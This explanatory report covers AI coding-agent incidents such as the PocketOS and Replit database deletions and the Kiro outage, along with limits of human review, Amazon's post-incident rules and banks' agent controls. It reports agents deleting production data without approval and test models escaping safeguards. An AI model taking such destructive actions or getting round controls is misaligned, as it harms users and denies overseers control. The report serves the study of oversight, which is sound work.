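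AI can cause outages indirectly by exposing flaws that companies then have to patch. Any patch can cause an outage, and a company under pressure may cut short the checks that should come before release. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that one of Anthropic's models had exposed. Even if a company takes the same care with each patch, installing more of them leads to more outages. Suppose one patch in 200 causes an outage. A bank that installs 100 patches a month would have an outage every two months on average, but if it had to install 1,000 a month, it would have five outages a month.

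Security specialists disagreed about whether such outages were avoidable. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called them a failure of implementation and told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered them part of a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. If he is right, a fair count would also include the break-ins that the patches prevented, which nobody can observe.

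The number of AI incidents in that week therefore depends on the definition. On current evidence, a count limited to agents that acted, gave wrong advice or wrote faulty code would include none of the eight organisations. If Warner's office is right, a count of everything "linked to AI" would include the NSA and the three banks. A chief information officer at one of those banks could honestly report either an AI incident or none in a survey.

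### Who has to report an outage

Regulators could collect some of the missing figures, but the main reporting duties in the EU and the US depend on what went wrong and who runs the system, not on whether an agent caused the incident.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, normally requires a company to notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Breaches include accidental deletion and unauthorised access, so an exposure like Meta's could qualify if it involved personal data covered by EU law, even if nobody misused the data.

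Whether a company must report an outage depends more on its industry. US banking regulators adopted a rule in 2021 that requires a bank to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer incident has occurred. The regulators' examples include a failed system change that causes widespread outages for customers, which is close to what reportedly happened at the banks in November. Regulators treat these notifications as confidential, so they don't add to the public record.

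The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires cloud providers and online marketplaces to send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and usually a final report within a month of that notification. A serious enough failure of AWS or Amazon's store in Europe could trigger this duty, but the Cost Explorer outage in mainland China and the collapse of North American orders on 5 March happened outside Europe. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but a general coding agent doesn't normally count as high-risk.

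A NIS2 final report must give the likely root cause, so it might mention an agent, but none of these rules specifically requires companies to report whether one was involved. Wang and colleagues list details that the public repositories lack and would make such reports more useful: how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. To calculate an incident rate from those reports, regulators would also need companies to disclose how many changes their agents make without causing an incident.

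## What human approval catches and misses

Wang and colleagues want incident reports to record whether an agent had to stop for approval. But an agent can stop for approval and still cause an incident. A person can prevent a harmful action only if they see it beforehand, understand its effects, and have time to think and the authority to refuse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or gets involved after the change.

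### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent is repairing the invented shop's checkout and asks an engineer to approve deleting a volume called "checkout-old". The deletion is safe only if the live checkout no longer uses that volume. The request doesn't include that information, and finding out might take ten minutes, during which customers can't pay. The engineer has full authority to refuse, but the delay and the need to find another way to repair the fault are reasons to approve.

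Approvers see only what the agent submits to them. Cursor didn't ask anyone before it deleted PocketOS's volume, and Meta's agent posted its answer without approval. A request can also come too late to reveal the mistake behind it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In half of the runs, the original error occurred within the first 18% of the work. The visible symptom typically appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. Someone who approves only the last step may see a sensible conclusion drawn from a false premise. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the runs.

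Even a clear request can mislead a reviewer who misunderstands their own permissions, as the engineer in the Cost Explorer outage did. Developers also rely on shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the experienced developers they interviewed treated test results as guarantees that code was correct. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), those developers also assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. Both shortcuts save time and presumably work on most days, which makes them hard to give up.

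An approval prompt gives the reviewer time to decide, which nobody watching the nine-second deletion at PocketOS would have had. How much time the reviewer has depends partly on how many other requests are waiting.

### Four hundred requests a day

If the shop's agents ask permission for every action, they might send an engineer 400 requests a day, or one every 72 seconds over eight hours. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take 200 minutes, and the engineer has to fit other work into the gaps between them.

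Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve prompts tend to stop paying close attention to them. Rest would help with fatigue, but it wouldn't remove automation bias, which can lead even an alert reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation. A related tendency, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approval prompts encourage anchoring because reviewers see the agent's proposal first and then have to look for faults in it.

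These problems are older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most. An engineer who used to repair the checkout by hand would probably have known what "checkout-old" was for, but after a year of approving an agent's repairs might have to look it up.

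A high approval rate is weak evidence that a company's engineers are fatigued. Suppose four of the shop's 400 daily requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests, and someone who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, the company would have to know which requests were harmful. It could plant some harmful requests and count how many the reviewer refused.

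### Thirty-six programmers and 71 hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the check. The researchers told participants at the start that the check covered only basic functionality.

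One participant didn't attempt their last task, so the results cover 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants missed the defect in 43 of them, or 61%. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find the reviews that missed one.

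Most participants did check the agent's work, but many of their checks couldn't have revealed the defect. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, nor would asking the agent to check its own work. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. The researchers traced how far each review got:

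| Stage the participant reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Tested a risk connected to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, making 28 in all. The largest drop is from checking anything to checking something relevant. Among those who had the decisive evidence, one in seven didn't recognise what it meant.

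Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Even the unsuccessful reviews averaged far longer than 30 seconds.

The experiment may be harder than real work in some ways and easier in others. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked important work more carefully. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers who didn't know the code, whereas engineers often know the system they review. Participants also judged finished code, which can be harder to assess than a single command. However, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary work, and a reviewer who hasn't seen one for weeks has less reason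 to look. Difficulty also varied widely, with participants fixing 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so 61% isn't a general rate for human error.

### Is review collapsing?

Laboratory results can't show what happens when a whole company adopts agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a code change submitted for review, and merging it adds it to the shared code. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

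By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if reviewers had been letting through many more faulty changes. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were not noticeably more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The proportion of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These results are good evidence that review at this company did not break down and let through a lot of bad code.

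However, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review tools covered about 84% by the end, up from 19%. Because the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests, people still did a larger number of substantive reviews than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, roughly 39 drew a written comment and 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every original 100, of which about 65 drew a comment and 99 had no human review.

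Reviewers approved roughly half of all pull requests without comment throughout the period. Some may have read the changes carefully, so comments are an imperfect measure of attention. But the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Rejecting a change would also have lowered the number management used to measure success, which in practice limits a reviewer's authority.

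Reverts are also a weak measure of harm. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects, production incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and the defect behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026 had gone unnoticed since July. The figures may have stayed stable because the AI reviewers were catching what people no longer looked for, because the agents' code needed less review, or because some faults hadn't yet surfaced. The study covers only code that goes through a pull request, so it offers no evidence about agents that act directly on production, as Kiro reportedly did.

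Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be overloaded. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Because the decline was nearly as steep for changes without detectable AI use, reviewers were probably not just neglecting machine-written code. They may have had too much to read, or some of the other code may also have been written with AI tools that left no trace.

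Studies of pull requests disagree about how much review code made with AI gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes people make with AI close without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents draw more comments on average than people's do, although they merge faster. A study by He and colleagues also found slightly more comments on AI-written pull requests, which took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Some of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement, since a long change can attract more comments in total but fewer per line.

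### Choosing the right twenty

The shop's engineer could spend the same 200 minutes differently, by reviewing the 20 riskiest requests for ten minutes each and letting the other 380 go ahead. Whether this is safer depends on a simple formula:

missed harmful actions = number of actions × share that are harmful × share of harmful actions missed

If 1% of the shop's 400 daily actions are harmful and quick reviews miss 60% of those, 2.4 harmful actions get through each day (400 × 0.01 × 0.6). If a ten-minute review misses only 20%, selective review does better only if the harmful actions are among the 20 the engineer reviews, because every harmful action among the other 380 gets through.

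| What the engineer reviews | Harmful actions reviewed | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, for 30 seconds each | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 that include all four harmful ones | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 that include two of the four | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.2 | 0.16 | 3.84 |

With these invented rates, the selection has to include at least half of the harmful actions to catch as many as a quick review of every action would. If quick reviews missed only 30% of harmful actions, the selection would have to include at least seven-eighths of them.

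That standard can be hard to meet. The model that Abreu and colleagues tested at Meta ranked code changes by risk, and the riskiest 5% accounted for 18.7% of the severe incidents. The shop would also be selecting 5% of requests, or 20 out of 400. If its selection were no better than the model's, 3.4 harmful actions a day would get through, more than if the engineer glanced at all 400 requests. But Meta's model had a harder job, because it looked for dangerous code among changes that already went through review and tests, whereas a simple rule can recognise a command to delete a production database.

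The formula also counts every miss equally, although deleting the order database is far worse than restarting the wrong server. A sensible way to choose which actions to review would take into account how likely a mistake is, how much damage it could do, and whether anyone could undo it. An engineer might reasonably review every permanent deletion, even if most of them are fine.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review different agents need. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and the researchers looked for the rule that would reach a target accuracy with the least clinician review. They highlight two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own,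 one using GPT-5.4 (72.8%) and one using Sonnet 5 (72.5%). To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the GPT-5.4 system's cases and 29.6% of the Sonnet 5 system's.

On 400 cases a day, that would be 157 reviews for one system and 118 for the other. Since both were wrong about equally often, the difference probably comes from how easily the rule could pick out each system's wrong answers. A company that compared only accuracy would have treated the systems as interchangeable and might have hired too few reviewers.

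Medical audits differ from production changes, and a 76% success rate would be far too low for commands that delete data. Relying on an agent's stated confidence is also riskier when the agent can act. According to Cursor's own explanation, which may be unreliable, the PocketOS deletion was based on a guess that it would affect only staging. An agent that acts on a wrong guess without pausing would be unlikely to flag that action for review.

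### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better selection alone won't solve the problem, because using agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can follow, so users make quick judgements. They also lose the skills they would need for slower ones, because they no longer do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues worry that careless oversight could also shape later systems, since companies train models on human feedback.

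Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and essay writing, and from users' own accounts. It makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how fast it happens among engineers who supervise agents. The Python experiment supports one part of the argument, that losing skill would probably mean missing more defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did. Dissanayake and colleagues studied only 36 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and they didn't follow anyone over months.

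Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticise approval checkpoints on different grounds. A checkpoint controls how much an agent does before it stops, but what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's whole deployment. Under Railway's old rules, for example, a customer could reverse a deletion made in the dashboard but not one sent through the API, even if the checkpoint was the same for both.

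Wang and colleagues identified 12 kinds of failure in public incidents, and all 12 occurred both when users were involved in every action and when agents worked largely alone. Adding checkpoints may therefore change the form a failure takes without preventing it. Some of the harm also fell on people who had never used the agent. An engineer answers the approval prompt, but the customers who lost access to Cost Explorer had no say in what Kiro did. Wang and colleagues call for controls between handing over a task completely and doing it by hand. They don't conclude that companies should abandon approval.

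Defenders of human review can reply that these are criticisms of bad review, and that people do much better when they review fewer things with better information. The Python experiment offers some support for this. Participants readily identified the agent's code as faulty when a failed check showed them what was wrong. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed all participants their results, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check the agent's work than before, but more of their checks tested something relevant. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from realising that the tasks contained traps, as one participant said. A company could produce a similar effect by telling reviewers which of their past approvals had caused trouble.

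Alertness can fade quickly, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the comparison is no more than a hint, but it fits older research on automation. A warning after each incident is unlikely to keep reviewers careful if the agent then works correctly for a month.

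It should also be possible to give reviewers better information. A team at Villanova University examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Showing reviewers this evidence would help them more than the agent's own summary does. However, the decisive line is much easier to find once the failure is known, and a tool that flagged every apparent contradiction would bring back the 400 requests.

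Many companies still supervised their agents closely in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and identified 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to give up some capability for more control.

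The figures don't measure how good that human involvement was. A person who steps in after ten steps may approve the next action, correct a mistake or only read the result. An agent can also do serious damage before then, since PocketOS lost its database to a single command. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks and events, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Since 2025, agents have also become able to work for longer, which makes frequent stops a greater burden for the companies using them.

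The case for selective review is therefore good, but a company has to do more than add an approval prompt. It has to decide which actions get a ten-minute review, give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come only from the agent, and accept that some repairs will have to wait. The shop would also need another safeguard for the 380 actions a day that nobody reviews, such as a way to undo them.

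## What companies changed after the incidents

After the incidents, Amazon added human review, first in its cloud division, AWS, and then in its online store. Several American banks concentrated on restricting what their agents could access. Meanwhile, AWS and other companies were promoting agents that need less human approval.

### A second person at AWS

AWS introduced several safeguards after the Cost Explorer outage of December 2025, but Amazon named only one in its rebuttal to the Financial Times, "mandatory peer review for production access". Employees had told the newspaper that Amazon normally required a second person's approval but that the engineers involved hadn't needed it. The new rule therefore seems mainly to extend an existing requirement to engineers who had been exempt.

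A colleague can approve an engineer's access to production without reviewing the changes made with it. At the invented online shop, for example, a colleague could approve an hour's access to repair the checkout, and the engineer's agent could then issue forty commands that the colleague never sees. Having to ask for access would still alert an engineer who thought they were working on a test copy. Amazon hasn't said whether the reviewer approves only the access or also what the engineer and the agent do with it.

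Quinn describes the rule as peer review of AI-generated changes, but Amazon's wording doesn't mention AI. A general rule also fits Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage. Quinn objects that peer review takes up engineers' time when Amazon has been laying off thousands of employees, and this objection applies whether or not the rule is specific to AI.

### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

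Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary rules that Amazon introduced after its store's outages in early March 2026. They applied to roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers and include ordering and payments. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the store's infrastructure, called the approach "controlled friction", meaning that Amazon would deliberately make its most important systems harder to change.

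Press reports of Amazon's internal documents describe four main requirements:

- Two people had to review each change.
- Engineers had to record the change and its approval in an internal tool.
- The change had to pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules.
- Directors and vice-presidents had to audit the changes that their organisations made to production.

A second reviewer catches more faults only if they notice different things from the first. If each reviewer misses 60% of faults and their misses are independent, 36% of faults will get past both. But if both trust the same outdated wiki page, they will miss the same faults, and the second reviewer will add almost nothing.

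The extra review also takes time. Suppose a team of 12 makes 60 changes a week and each review takes half an hour. With one reviewer per change, the team spends 30 hours a week on review, or two and a half hours per person. With two reviewers, each person spends five hours, or six if the team shrinks to ten people and still makes 60 changes. The company limited the rules to 335 systems, which kept review time down elsewhere.

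The audits make it riskier for engineers to skip the process, as the operator behind the outage of 5 March had done. They can't prevent an outage caused by the audited change, because the vice-president reviews it after its release.

If the 90 days began around the meeting of 10 March, they ended in early June. Amazon doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it then lifted the rules, extended them or replaced them with permanent ones, and it hasn't published any results.

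A fall in outages during those 90 days would have been weak evidence that the rules worked. According to Roytburg, the store had four high-severity incidents in the week before the meeting. A company that introduces rules after an unusually bad week will probably see outages fall even if the rules have no effect. Amazon could learn more by comparing the 335 systems with similar ones that the rules didn't cover, or by counting the faults that only the second reviewer caught.

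### Did AI-assisted changes need a senior engineer's approval?

The best-known rule from March, Amazon's requirement for senior approval of changes made with AI, may never have existed in the form most people heard about. *Amazon is putting more guardrails around AI coding after AWS outages* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" a senior colleague's approval for any change they make with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* also presented this as a new rule.

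In its post of 11 March, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". A spokesperson also told Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate to suggest that these engineers now needed senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

The Financial Times seems to have changed its wording. In the copy of its article on an Italian university's mailing list, the engineers "require" the approval, without "will now", and the sentence still cites Treadwell's briefing note. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its assertions, and this may have been one of them. If so, the newspaper withdrew its claim that the rule was new but still attributed the rule to the note.

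Both sides could be right if the note described a practice that some teams already followed. The sentence may instead have described a proposal that Amazon abandoned. Someone removed a reference to AI from the note before the meeting and could have removed the sign-off rule too. Amazon may also have introduced the rule and wrongly denied it, but the newspaper appears to have changed its wording, which makes that less likely.

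If the reported 90-day rules took effect, everyone who changed the 335 systems faced new approval requirements, including engineers who used AI tools. In that case, Amazon's denial is accurate only if it refers to requirements specific to AI use.

The evidence suggests that Treadwell's note mentioned senior approval for AI-assisted changes, but not that Amazon adopted a new company-wide rule. *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*, a later article in The Decoder about new AWS products, describes a policy requiring experienced engineers to approve all AI-generated code. It doesn't strengthen the evidence for such a rule, because it gives no new source. It also mentions the policy in a passage about incidents at AWS, although Treadwell's note was about the store.

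A rule that covered only AI-assisted changes would also be hard to enforce. An engineer who asks an agent for the right setting and then types it by hand has made an AI-assisted change, but it looks like any other change. Amazon would have to rely on engineers to declare their use of AI, and those in a hurry would have a reason not to.

### How far was this a return to human review?

Roytburg's headline says Amazon is putting humans "further back in the loop", and Canadian Occupational Safety calls the programme a large experiment in reintroducing human checks. Both descriptions are partly right. With two reviewers and an audit by executives, people give each change more attention. Roytburg, citing CNBC, also reports that Treadwell announced the new checks in the same note that mentioned the lack of safeguards for AI.

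Amazon's reported rules covered critical changes made with or without AI. That was sensible, because the much larger outage of 5 March had no known connection to AI. The company's ordinary release process already included peer review, so the programme added to human review rather than restoring it.

The rules were also temporary. Treadwell told staff that the meeting would cover "short immediate term initiatives", and Amazon reportedly planned to use the 90 days to strengthen longer-term safeguards, including automated ones. This suggests that Amazon treated additional reviewers as a stopgap until software could do more of the checking. It is not publicly known whether the store had that software by the end of the 90 days.

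Meanwhile, AWS was developing automated review for its customers. In June 2026 it previewed two features of its DevOps Agent, The Decoder reports. One checks each code change against a team's plain-language requirements and looks for dependencies in other repositories that the change might break. The other devises tests for the change and runs them in an environment that resembles production. These features could help overloaded reviewers, but AWS hasn't said that the store uses them.

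### The claim about job cuts

Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes this. The claim is plausible, because fewer engineers would mean fewer reviewers and fewer people who remember how an old system works or which wiki page is out of date. But nobody has published figures that test it.

The timing only partly supports the idea that job cuts contributed to the incidents. Roytburg reports that Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The briefing note traced the trend of incidents back to the third quarter of 2025, before either round, so these cuts can't have started the trend, though they could have made it worse. Amazon had also cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, but a two-year delay would need explaining. Roytburg adds that the October cuts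 fell mostly on middle managers, who may have reviewed less code than the engineers they managed.

Amazon was encouraging employees to use AI during the same period, which makes the effects hard to separate. 404 Media reports that the company ranked employees by how much they used AI tools on an internal leaderboard, since shut down. Amazon said the leaderboard had achieved its purpose, but several employees suspected it was shut down because of cheating and wasteful use. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. This is evidence of pressure to use the tools, but 404 Media doesn't connect that pressure to any outage.

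Even Quinn doesn't think Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe. If he is right, there may be no increase for the job cuts to explain. Amazon could test whether the cuts led to more outages by comparing incidents before and after them in teams that lost many people and teams that lost few, adjusting for how many changes each team made.

### What the banks restricted

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized banks had tightened controls on their own agents after the escape of OpenAI's test models in July and the break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters, whose story also ran in Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, reported that no bank had suffered such an incident. Several had set up teams to study how the models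 got past their restrictions and whether their own systems had the same weaknesses.

The measures fall into three groups:

| Aim | What banks were doing |
|---|---|
| Limit what an agent can do | Narrowing its credentials and permissions, separating it from critical systems, and limiting how long it runs and how much work it does |
| Keep evidence | Recording which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved, and storing those records where the agent can't alter them |
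| Keep working without it | Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent, and testing fallback processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews |

The fallback processes are other ways of doing the agent's work. A bank that has handed fraud detection to an agent can't safely switch the agent off unless something else can detect fraud in the meantime. A kill switch also has to stop any programs the agent has started, so the banks were looking for ways to identify them. These programs may keep running after the bank disconnects the agent.

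Banks were also studying how to detect agents using employees' credentials. Giving each agent its own identity makes this possible in principle, because the bank then has a record of which credentials the agent should be using. At companies where agents normally inherit an engineer's permissions, the same behaviour would look like ordinary work.

The banks record whether a person approved an action, but most of these controls don't depend on anyone approving or watching what the agent does. One source told Reuters the July incident had shown that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Replit's users had already learned this from the deletion of Lemkin's database.

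All this comes from unnamed sources, and several details come from only one of them, so it isn't clear how many banks took each step. The Hugging Face incident probably made this work more urgent, but some of the controls existed before July, and the banks only tested or extended them. Regulators may also have contributed. In June, The Financial Express reported that the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, were already asking banks about kill switches, human oversight and contingency plans during routine examinations.

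### Tools that need less approval over time

While Amazon's store was adding reviewers, AWS was preparing AWS Continuum, a security product designed to need fewer of them. AWS announced it in June 2026 for selected pilot customers. Continuum finds security flaws in a company's code and ranks them by their importance to the business. It then tries to exploit each flaw in an isolated environment to confirm that the danger is real, and proposes a repair such as a code patch or a narrower permission.

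Continuum starts in "learn mode", in which a person must approve each repair. AWS says customers can move it to "enforce mode" as they gain confidence, so that it carries out some repairs itself. Customers choose the categories and risk levels for which it can do this. On the product page, AWS suggests letting Continuum apply quick repairs that are easy to reverse, while lasting ones go through the team's usual process.

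This is a form of selective review, and it matches AWS's more general advice on coding agents. AWS suggests that automated checks may be enough for many low-risk changes, while riskier ones warrant a human checkpoint. Sorting repairs by whether they can be undone is sound, although a reversible repair can still cause an outage until someone reverses it.

The difficult decision is when to leave learn mode. Suppose the shop's engineers approve 100 of Continuum's repairs and none causes a problem. The failure rate could still be almost 3%, because a run of 100 successes would happen about one time in 20 at that rate. If Continuum then made 1,000 repairs a month unsupervised, up to 30 a month could go wrong. The shop would need about 3,000 successes in a row to bring that figure down to one a month.

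The record is useful only if people notice failures. An engineer who approves repairs without reading them will soon have a long list of approvals, and a repair with a hidden defect may look like a success for months. When engineers do reject bad proposals, the successes show how well Continuum performs with their help, so the shop should also count the rejections before deciding how well Continuum would perform alone.

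### Should agents answer the alarm first?

Most large online services have engineers "on call", so an alarm can summon one of them at any hour. Software has long handled some of these alarms alone. According to LeadDev, Facebook's system has rebooted servers and fixed hardware faults for years, but it carries out predefined actions for known problems. An AI agent can investigate a problem that nobody has written instructions for.

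In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to alarms first. In his view, companies set alarms to go off rarely because each one interrupts an engineer's work or sleep. If agents investigated instead, a company could monitor many small warning signs, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for that day of the week. The agents would close false alarms, repair what they could and call a person only for something new. Tane is building a product that does this, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

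His proposal keeps more human approval than its title suggests. He wants most investigations to end in a pull request, with the evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. The engineer would be judging a diagnosis the agent had already made, from evidence the agent had chosen, and so would be prone to the anchoring that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The proposal would also allow automatic repairs.

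Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company's AI model, Claude, responds first when the automated building and testing of its code fails. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. An engineer asked a colleague to switch it off, and Claude confirmed that the tests were running again.

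The engineer who built the system writes that Claude's first diagnosis isn't always right but gives no error rate, and Anthropic sells the product. A failed test run also usually does less immediate harm than a failed checkout, and engineers still need approval to merge code changes. But the engineer also runs a separate agent that gradually turns new features on or off while watching for problems. It has his permissions, inherited in much the same way as Kiro's, and acts on a live release without stopping for approval at each step.

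Tane assumes that an agent will recognise its limits and call a person. In response, Hochstein warned that agents could make a complex incident worse before anyone joins. He worries that they will keep trying instead of calling for help, and that engineers might even have to fight agents that repeat failed repairs.

He draws on the study of control systems. A controller has to be complex to cope with many different situations, but that complexity also makes its behaviour harder to predict when something goes wrong. He cites the crashes of Air France flight 447 and Boeing's 737 MAX, to which automation contributed. He argues that better models may not help, because more capable agents could behave even less like a human colleague. These analogies make the danger plausible but don't show how often on-call agents would fail this way.

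The trial Tane recommends wouldn't settle the disagreement. He suggests giving an agent read-only access, pointing it at the team's noisiest alarm for two weeks and counting how often engineers reach a conclusion that it missed. This is an easy, safe way to find out whether the agent can deal with routine alarms. But an incident that happens once every two years probably won't occur in those two weeks, and an agent with read-only access can't make an incident worse, so the trial wouldn't show whether one with more access would.

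A team could test Hochstein's scenario by breaking a copy of its system in ways the agent hasn't encountered, letting the agent attempt repairs, and recording when it calls for help. The team should also practise removing the agent's access before engineers start their own repair, so that they and the agent don't change the same system at once.

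## Which safeguards would have prevented each incident

Amazon responded to its incidents mainly by adding reviewers, while the banks tightened what their agents could access. Neither measure would have stopped every incident in the earlier sections. The table below compares six safeguards across five incidents that involved AI and one that reportedly didn't, Amazon's outage of 5 March. It assumes a strong version of each safeguard:

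- Least privilege with a separate identity: the agent signs in as itself, with its own narrow permissions.
- Two-person approval: the system holds each change to production until a second person approves that particular change.
- Pre-deployment validation: automated checks test the change and ask whether its values make sense for the live system.
- Staged rollout: the first servers to receive the change have their own alarms.
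- Delayed deletion with independent backups: nothing disappears for 72 hours, and the agent's credentials can't reach the copies.
- Source-age check: an AI tool can't base advice on an old internal page until the page's owner confirms it.

"Prevents" means the safeguard would probably have stopped the harm, based on the most credible public account. "Cannot be told" means the answer depends on unpublished facts.

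| Incident | Least privilege, separate identity | Two-person approval | Pre-deployment validation | Staged rollout | Delayed deletion, independent backups | Source-age check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | Prevents | Prevents | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Amazon, 2 March | No effect | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Limits the damage | No effect | Prevents |
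| Amazon, 5 March (no reported AI role) | No effect | Cannot be told | Prevents | Limits the damage | No effect | No effect |
| Meta | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | No effect | Cannot be told |
| PocketOS | Prevents | Prevents | No effect | No effect | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Replit | Prevents | Prevents | No effect | No effect | Limits the damage | No effect |

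Narrower permissions or an enforced second approval would probably have prevented all three deletions, but neither clearly helps when an employee acts on wrong advice. Ten of the 36 entries are marked "cannot be told". Five of those concern Meta, which hasn't released the agent's answer or the change that followed it.

### Giving the agent its own identity

Kiro reportedly worked with its engineer's credentials, so the control plane couldn't distinguish its commands from the engineer's. A company can avoid this by registering the agent as a separate user, with a role written for its task. When the agent starts, the platform that runs it issues temporary credentials for that role, and the control plane checks each command against the agent's permissions instead of the engineer's. The logs then show which commands the agent sent. The company can revoke the agent's access without locking out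 the engineer, and can require approval for the agent's commands even if the engineer is exempt.

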